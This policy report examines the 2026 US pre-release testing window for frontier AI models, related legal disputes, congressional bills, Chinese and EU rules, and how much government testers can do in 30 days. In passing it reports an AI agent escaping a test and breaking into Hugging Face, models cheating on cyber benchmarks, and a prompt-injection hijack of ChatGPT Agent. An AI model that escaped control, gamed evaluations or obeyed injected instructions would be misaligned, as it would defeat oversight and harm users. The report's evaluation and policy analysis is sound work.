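| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July, for everyone | 19 | Export controls |
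| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July, for everyone | 13 | Informal request |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | "Over the coming days" | Not clear | Not clear |

The dates for Anthropic's models come from the company's own account, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms the public launch of GPT-5.6. All three measured waits ended before officials completed the framework in August, so they show how the government improvised rather than how the finished window works.

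GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go first to "a limited set of organizations" and then to paying users within days. That resembles a short trusted-partner stage, but companies also stagger launches for commercial and technical reasons. The index of withheld records that Protect Democracy obtained is better evidence that the window was operating by then, because it lists emails about approved partners as late as 17 September.

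Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 dates from September, and the company announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Google's Gemini 4 was available by December. The window didn't stop frontier releases that autumn. How much it slowed them can't be determined from launch dates alone, because that also depends on when each developer was first ready to launch.

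OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 does not belong in the table because the company pulled the release itself, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Developers sometimes hold models back for their own reasons, so a late release does not always mean the government delayed it.

### Whether this amounts to a licence

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote the Foundation for American Innovation post that called the order a de facto licensing regime. He had made the argument when Trump signed the order, before the government had restricted any model, and by 26 June he considered it proven. Conner reached a similar view from the government's combined actions. In his account, no single step created a licence, but the export controls were an implicit threat to every later model, which made the rest of the scheme compulsory.

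The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, but that clause governs only how officials may read the order's own section on frontier models. It does not limit Commerce's export powers, which come from a statute passed in 2018. The administration could comply fully with the clause and still punish a developer that skipped the window.

Kessler came close to saying that it would. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. According to S&P Global's account of the hearing, Kessler answered that companies were now aware his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread if they bypassed the order's process. His answer is the best evidence for Ball and Conner, because he runs the export-control bureau and was speaking on the record. It is also very hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance, earlier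 the same month, that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. That assurance was legally accurate, because Commerce had sent OpenAI no letter, but it was a poor guide to what a sensible general counsel would advise.

A good deal of evidence, however, suggests that companies may comply with a request because they agree with it or expect to benefit, rather than out of fear. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The leading developers may also want this kind of arrangement. Heath argues that large firms gain legitimacy and a protected position from a partnership with the White House, and cites a Politico report that OpenAI planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations. Even in its protest of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a transparent process set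 out in statute.

The word "licence" also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. An applicant for a licence usually knows what to submit and what standard to meet. Ball's sharpest complaint was that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements. The arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June looks more like a veto that officials could use at their discretion for each model. That is arguably worse for a developer than a licence, because no amount of preparation guarantees approval.

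The critics are broadly right about the summer of 2026, at least for closed models that officials considered as dangerous as Mythos. Their case is weaker for the autumn, when the government had a framework and developers released several models without another public confrontation. That could mean the process had become routine, or that developers had stopped testing its limits. It would be a clean test if a leading developer launched a covered model without offering it to the government first.

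### Whether a developer could win in court

Because the order invokes no statute, a court would probably not let the government enforce the window directly. A lawsuit would be about the other powers the government could use to pressure developers into complying. Most of the legal attention has gone to one of these, export controls.

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told teiss that Commerce had never used it before. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It fits the worry about hackers, but it does not obviously justify requiring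 licences for ordinary chatbot users, such as a Canadian accountant.

A more basic difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

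Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access is a little like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but sharing object code, the version that machines run, does not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a chatbot a controlled export.

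Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Working instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify. But this would be a better argument for blocking those answers than for blocking a whole model, and it would depend on how well the developer's safeguards worked, which was the point in dispute.

The government would have the weaker case on the statute's text but might still win. Judges tend to defer on national security, and Forecast International recalled that some lawyers had expected the supply-chain designation to fail as soon as it was challenged in court. The 2018 Act also exempts Commerce's export decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not merely that it decided badly.

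#### Free speech

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. A developer could argue that releasing a model is a form of publishing. The government would reply that it is restricting what software does rather than what anyone says. Courts considered a version of this question in 1990s cases about encryption software, but they have not settled it for AI models.

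Export law already protects free expression to some extent by exempting software that a company has published widely. Harvard Law Review considers this exemption a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the rules. But the company's other main argument is that users never receive the model itself, which makes it hard to maintain that Anthropic has published it.

#### Suing after saying yes

A developer that agrees to a request has a further problem, because the government will say the company chose the delay. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped selling the books, the publishers sued, and the Court refused to treat the distributor's compliance as voluntary. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024),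 the Court confirmed that officials may not use threats against third parties to suppress speech they dislike.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) supports the other side. The Court turned away people who blamed government pressure for social media companies' decisions to remove posts, because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the harm. OpenAI would face the same objection over GPT-5.6. It could cite what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, but the government could cite OpenAI's statements that it had other reasons for a phased release and saw the preview as the best route to a wide launch.

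Anthropic was in a stronger position to sue because it had received a binding order, but it chose to comply and negotiate. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued instead. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive, according to Mayer Brown and The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick had reserved the right to change the terms again.

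Whatever the merits of a lawsuit, the timing favours the government. Anthropic's suit over the supply-chain dispute was still in the courts in late June, months after the designation, while GPT-5.6 was delayed by 13 days. A developer that sues over a delay that short will almost certainly have launched before a final ruling, and it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. O'Brien noted that both companies were also considering stock market listings, which would make it a bad time for an open fight with the government.

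### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

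The accord is a little more binding than the window. Its companies and deadlines are public, so anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor, whereas outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has offered the government a model. The accord also includes Meta and SpaceX, which some people familiar with the August framework thought might not have to take part in it.

A voluntary window is much less binding than an export-control letter, because a company doesn't break the law by missing a deadline. Safety teams and auditors also don't give the government a say over when a particular model is released. Even if an auditor finds that a company's controls are poor, the company could still launch.

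That could change without a new statute. Agencies could make a clean audit a condition of federal contracts, and a company that falsely advertised its compliance could face a claim for deceiving customers. The audit's findings could also give Commerce better reasons for its next letter than it offered in June.

The White House's AI task force may take the matter further. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It has asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to report on the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of models. Sacks, who reportedly helped stop the May draft of the order, co-leads that council.

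## Windows set by law in Congress, China and the European Union

A statute could require developers to give the government access, instead of relying on pressure as the June order does. It could also penalise developers that refuse and, in return, put limits on officials. China and the European Union (EU) already have binding rules for new models, though of very different kinds. Congress has only bills, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

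### The bills in Congress

Mandatory testing had supporters in both parties before the window existed. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. On 21 July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to test frontier models before deployment. The same day, OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, an AI software platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

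Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board and required access to new models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the same day Trump and several AI companies signed their voluntary accord.

The order's 30 days are a maximum, ending when trusted partners get the model, while the bill's 45 days would have been a minimum wait before release. In the hypothetical timetable for the US window, government testers got a model on 20 January 2027 and the public got it on 4 March. If "release" means public release, a 45-day rule would have delayed it by only two days, to 6 March. The rule would have made a bigger difference to a developer that wanted to offer the government five days, which the order allows.

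*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three other bills that were still under discussion in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

#### The SAFE AI Act

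Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

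The tests would come before internal deployment as well as release. This is a big change from the June order, which covers who gets a model next but includes little on how the developer uses it in the meantime. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good argument for the change, because one of the models involved was an internal prototype and a check just before launch would have come too late. But a slow test would also hurt the developer more, because it could not use its best model for its own research while it waited.

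The draft would also let CAISI go beyond testing and require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. She said companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs emphasised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

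The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill was signed. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, most of it would not apply to developers until 1 September 2028. Mythos Preview appeared only eight months ago, so nobody can predict with much confidence what the evaluators would be testing by then.

#### The MONITOR Act

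Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing requirement, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would do the assessments. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

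Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. That describes who decides accurately, but a statutory licence could be better for developers than an unwritten one, provided it came with a published standard and a decision that a court could review.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but the two are still talking. The revision relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

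The July version also barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The restriction was the most controversial part of the bill, and the revision no longer overrides stronger state laws.

### How the July FRONTIER Act would work

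The July text spells out procedures that the June order does not specify. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers can apply this test to themselves far more easily than a secret benchmark, but it is cruder because it measures the size of the training run and not what the model can do.

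The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, which looks like a mistake. The bill directs the regulator to account for improvements in efficiency, which let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. A threshold that can only go up would miss more of these models each year.

The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a report on a new model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments. They could publish it on launch day, so the bill imposes no waiting period. The heavier duties depend on a developer's income and spending. A developer would need a private verifier only if, over the previous three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

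The verifier would assess the company's safety practices at least every six months but would not have to clear each model. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

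#### What it would have meant for Fable 5

A suspension would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and hand over the information behind the order. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it only on new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

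This would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Commerce could not have used an export-control letter against Fable 5 on that ground. It would have had to argue in writing that the model threatened a catastrophe. The public evidence falls well short of showing such a threat, because the bypass produced only what much weaker models could also produce.

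The protections have two weaknesses. Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving another reason, such as ordinary concern about foreign access to American technology. The protections are also slow compared with the harm. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, but a provisional order could last more than twice that long before a court could review it on anything other than constitutional grounds. A company in Anthropic's position might therefore get its model back before a court ruled.

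### Government testers or private verifiers

The bills differ mainly in who does the assessing. SAFE gives the job to government staff, while MONITOR and FRONTIER give it to independent verification organisations. This affects how long developers wait and how easily they could influence the result.

#### Delay

Government evaluators working inside a company could start well before a model is finished, so they might barely delay its launch. This depends on having enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a mandatory gate is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for few leading AI researchers, since a single one can cost a large part of that.

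If testers fall behind because they are short of staff, some models will be released unchecked if developers may launch once a deadline passes, or delayed if developers must wait for approval. MONITOR requires approval, so a backlog would delay developers' launches, whoever caused it. A lawmaker who wants to require testing before release therefore has to decide the testers' budget together with the rule for what happens when they miss a deadline.

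The private verification industry barely exists, though verifiers could pay market salaries and expand as demand grew. Under the July FRONTIER text, the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government first licensed one with room for clients. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill sets up the office responsible for this licensing in one line of its definitions.

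The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. A government could probably assign a dedicated team to each of five companies, but it could not do so for fifty.

#### Capture

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. Private verifiers are vulnerable to capture under FRONTIER because the developer chooses and hires its own verifier. A verifier that is too strict may lose one of very few possible clients.

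The July text tries to deal with this. A verifier would need to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. It would also have to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a more favourable draft.

One argument for a market in verifiers is that the science of testing is immature. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues against Congress simply funding CAISI, on the grounds that the necessary tests do not exist yet. It says licensing would bring money and talent to a field that now depends on a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, made a similar case in a statement published by Capitol Releases, calling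 for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

Competition improves a product only when customers want a better one and can recognise it, so it may not improve verifiers. A developer may prefer a lenient verifier, and if nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing, the government will struggle to identify the lenient ones. The July text also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct. The main thing holding them accountable for real-world outcomes would be the threat of losing their licence after the damage was done.

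Government testers don't depend on developers for business, but developers can still influence them. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may start to see things its way, and some will hope to work there. Government testers also answer to politicians. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company could reasonably worry that a government evaluator's verdict would depend on the company's relations with the administration. Private verifiers are somewhat less exposed to political pressure but more exposed to pressure from industry.

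Government testers look like the better choice for the next few years if Congress funds them, because there are few companies to test and a system of private verifiers would have to be built from almost nothing. Without that funding, SAFE could lead to long delays or superficial tests, and private verifiers would have the advantage of being paid from another source.

### China's filing rule

China has required a check before public launch since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The rule covers services offered to the public in China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. It does not cover companies that only use a model internally or only serve customers abroad.

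The developer first assesses its own service, then sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials put their own questions to the model, and the national office makes the final decision. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the process.

A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, set out what developers had to test, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version listed 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of others' rights. It required a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Developers had to draw a sample of at least 1,000 from the bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of the sample.

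The standard also required a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second requirement stopped a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounded political.

The process has no firm deadline, and a company cannot treat the lack of a reply as approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first attempt without a clear explanation, asked its peers what to change, and passed the second time after months. Baidu gave its chatbot Ernie Bot a limited launch on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, 168 days later, although the rule had been in force for only the last two weeks of that period.

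Despite long waits, the regulator had filed 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. Many were products for particular industries, so these figures don't show that a frontier model would get through the process quickly.

China's rule restricts releases more strongly than the US window but covers different dangers. Its numerical pass marks concern what a chatbot says, while the US benchmark measures how well a model can hack. A model with remarkable hacking skills could therefore pass in China, and a model could fail there over an answer about history. The process also has no trusted-partner stage, so hospitals and banks get no head start on patching. Because the rule applies to public services, publishing a model's weights does not in itself trigger it, but a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights must submit a filing.

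### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act requires developers to document and reduce risks, but not to wait for permission before release. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of FRONTIER's threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models with similar capabilities.

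A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the developer knows it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice can come well before launch. But the notice doesn't give officials a copy of the model, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and keep technical documentation for the authorities. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

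A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model's risks by launch. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused and has to show in another way that it complies with the law.

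The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Acting through the AI Office, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious problem, it can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Ignoring a request can bring a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

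The EU's AI Act gives developers more formal protection than the US order does. They can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, respond to preliminary findings before a fine, and go to the EU's courts. The Act's lighter treatment of open-source models does not extend to models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights of a very large model does not reduce its developer's obligations.

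The AI Office therefore has more power over a model after launch than CAISI does, but a smaller role before launch, with no guaranteed period of exclusive access and no say in choosing early users. The European system relies on the developer to find out before launch whether a model could, for example, break into a hospital's network.

### The designs side by side

The table compares the three US bills with the rules in China and the EU, using the July text of FRONTIER. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison leaves open.

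| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER (July) | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Release of an advanced model | Training above 10^26 operations; private assessment only for the largest developers | Launch of a public service in China that could influence opinion | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation |
| How long it lasts | — | — | No wait before launch; assessments at least every six months | No firm limit; companies report months | No wait before launch; notice due within two weeks |
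| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verifiers | The developer, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | The developer, then the internet regulator | The developer; the AI Office can run its own evaluation |
| Does silence mean consent? | — | No, approval is required | No consent needed | No | No consent needed |
| Can officials block release? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by emergency order | Yes | Yes, mainly after launch |
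| Can the developer appeal? | Sponsors promise due process | — | Yes, at a hearing and then in court | Through general administrative law | Yes, to the Commission and EU courts |
| Open-weight models | — | — | Covered; publishing weights can require a new report | Publishing weights is not covered; public services are | Covered if they pose systemic risk |

None of the measures in the table includes a trusted-partner stage like the one in the US window, so a law modeled on any of them could improve model testing without giving anyone extra time to patch.

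The July FRONTIER text comes closest to dealing with open weights. It treats later publication of a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, which makes sense because publication removes the developer's control. An emergency order would also cover modified copies. But the order would bind the developer and people working with the developer, so it would do little about anyone else who had already downloaded the weights.

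### Who wants binding rules, and who objects

OpenAI called for mandatory evaluation gates in September 2026, three months after it complained about the government's handling of GPT-5.6. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top executive had endorsed compulsory third-party safety reviews. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that OpenAI had also openly advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first global AI safety summit in 2023.

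OpenAI was more likely attracted to FRONTIER in July by the prospect of one federal law replacing several state ones than by a chance to burden smaller competitors. Big companies can afford to comply with rules that would cripple small ones, but FRONTIER's most expensive duties apply only to companies about as large as OpenAI. The revised bill would no longer replace the state laws, so OpenAI's response to it will be a better test of how much the company wants regulation for its own sake.

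Safety advocates want rules that companies cannot negotiate away. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the July bill limits state law and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Institute for Security and Technology puts more weight on liability for severe harms, which it thinks would back a developer's other obligations with real consequences. SAFE comes closest to meeting these demands because it combines federal standards with liability and allows stronger state laws.

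The usual objection to binding rules is that they would slow American companies while rivals abroad, whom Congress can't easily reach, carried on. China's filing rule weakens this objection a little, since Chinese companies also wait, sometimes for months, to launch public services at home. In the meantime, though, they can still use their models for research and publish the weights.

The strength of this objection therefore varies greatly by bill. It is weak against FRONTIER, which lets a developer launch on the day it publishes its report. It is stronger against MONITOR, where a slow approval would cost the developer sales. It is strongest against SAFE, because a test that blocks internal use can also delay the next model. Supporters of SAFE could reply that this delay is partly intended, since the bill would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, but they would then need to defend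 a slower pace openly and explain how China would respond.

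## What government testers can learn in 30 days

Testing a frontier model takes about seven steps. Testers get access and set up their equipment, run automated benchmarks, try to bring out the model's full abilities, and have experts attempt real attacks with it. They then attack the model's safeguards, report their findings, and retest after the developer makes fixes. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days for all of this before trusted partners get the model.

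The table shows a plan for such a campaign for the hypothetical model that reaches government testers on 20 January 2027, along with plans for the 14 days that some in industry wanted and the 90 days in the May draft. The number of days for each step is an assumption.

| Step | 30-day plan | Dates in the 30-day plan | 14-day plan | 90-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and set-up | 3 days | 20–22 January | 3 days | 3 days |
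| Automated benchmarks | 3 | 23–25 January | 2 | 3 |
| Elicitation | 7 | 26 January–1 February | 2 | 20 |
| Expert-led tests | 6 | 2–7 February | 2 | 21 |
| Safeguard testing | 5 | 8–12 February | 3 | 20 |
| Reporting | 2 | 13–14 February | 1 | 3 |
| Repair and retest | 4 | 15–18 February | 1 | 20 |

These are calendar days. Testers who took weekends and Presidents' Day off would have only 21 working days, and the plan's two days for writing the report fall on a weekend.

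With more staff, a second team could attack the safeguards while the first was still measuring capabilities. The 30-day plan would then leave nine days for repairs instead of four, but the developer would have to finish its safeguards sooner.

### Measuring what the model can do

To set up their tests, testers need a version of the model without safeguards, tools that let it act as an agent, a network for it to attack, and a record of everything it does. For one set of tests in 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototype safeguards, model variants with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. Providing these took custom engineering, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

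Testers' access can also be faulty. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, but up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it wanted were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Automated benchmarks are quick because a computer can score them, but the scores can be too high. OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, in which a model attacks 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got full marks even at the lowest effort setting tested. In one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it had memorized. OpenAI also built a newer version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

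Models sometimes look up the answers during tests. CAISI read transcripts of models attempting 40 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark. According to NIST, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the internet, and one in which the company's o3 had. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to check how a model got its score, which can take longer than running the test.

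This should be less of a problem for the order's secret benchmark, since nobody can post the answers online. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the secret tasks have to pass through them. The NSA could avoid that by running the model on its own machines, but set-up would take longer.

Scores can also be too low, which is why testers need time for elicitation. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere in between. Testers can get a closer estimate by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

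Test results also depend on how much computing power the agent can use. UK AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changed its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A tester who can't afford much computing could therefore pass a model that a well-funded attacker would find very useful.

Experts can reduce both kinds of error by giving the model a target with no published answers. OpenAI's staff asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, using up to 64 helper agents. The staff supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

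The 30-day plan allows six days for expert tests, enough time to carry out the 41-hour browser attack and repeat it. The attack would use nearly all of the two days allowed in the 14-day plan, and testers who stopped after the first success would have attacked the wrong version.

Testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI used for comparison, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, meaning one with all its defences in place, but OpenAI's staff had seen Astra break into software they also called hardened. Irregular and OpenAI may have used the word differently, but a government with only Irregular's result would have had less reason to worry.

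### Attacking the safeguards and repairing them

The most detailed public account of government safeguard testing covers work on OpenAI's products in 2025. In May, UK AISI began attacking the protections meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's protections on many forbidden requests. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week until after ChatGPT Agent launched in July and GPT-5 in August.

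UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product, including settings that had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. For others, it retrained its classifiers. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in reporting success, but OpenAI says UK AISI judged the safeguards to be much stronger.

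This is probably the best public example of government testers getting weaknesses fixed before a launch, although OpenAI did not say how many fixes came before each launch. But the work lasted about three months, and OpenAI deliberately did not tie it to a single launch, so it wasn't a pre-release window. OpenAI concluded that continuous work of this kind can go deeper than one-off tests before release. OpenAI has an interest in avoiding launch delays, but the limits of a 30-day window support its conclusion. At one round a week, testers could fit about four rounds into 30 days if they did nothing else, and the 30-day plan has time for only one.

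CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an AI system that can operate a computer for its user, but only after the launch. CAISI had used its early access to learn how the product worked, and then attacked the released version. At first the flaws looked useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them, but CAISI's researchers got past those protections by hijacking the agent with malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

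OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. With longer early access, testers might have found them before launch, but a strict deadline could also have ended the testing while the flaws still looked harmless.

Repairs to safeguards can take much longer. In June 2026 Anthropic took 18 days to train a new classifier for Fable 5 and get the government to lift its export controls. To leave 18 days for a repair in the 30-day plan, testers would have to find a problem of that size by 31 January, but they don't start attacking the safeguards until 8 February.

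Safeguard tests can also miss things, as Amazon showed by getting around Fable's protections after both governments had helped to test them.

More computing power can also help testers find ways around a model's safeguards. Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards, with more information than ordinary users get about what the system blocked, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help write attacks, although OpenAI may not have judged those by the same criteria. One part of its automated testing used about 200,000 hours on A100-class AI chips, equivalent to running roughly 280 of them continuously for 30 days.

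### What 14 or 90 days would change

Set-up takes three days in all three plans, which is a tenth of the 30-day window but about a fifth of the 14-day one. In 14 days, testers could still run the benchmarks and probably tell whether a model is a big step up from the last one. They would lose most of the time for elicitation and have no time for a second attempt at a long expert-led attack or for any repair that takes more than a day. A 14-day window may be enough for a government that mainly wants advance notice of what a model can do, but it is too short for one that wants weak safeguards fixed before launch.

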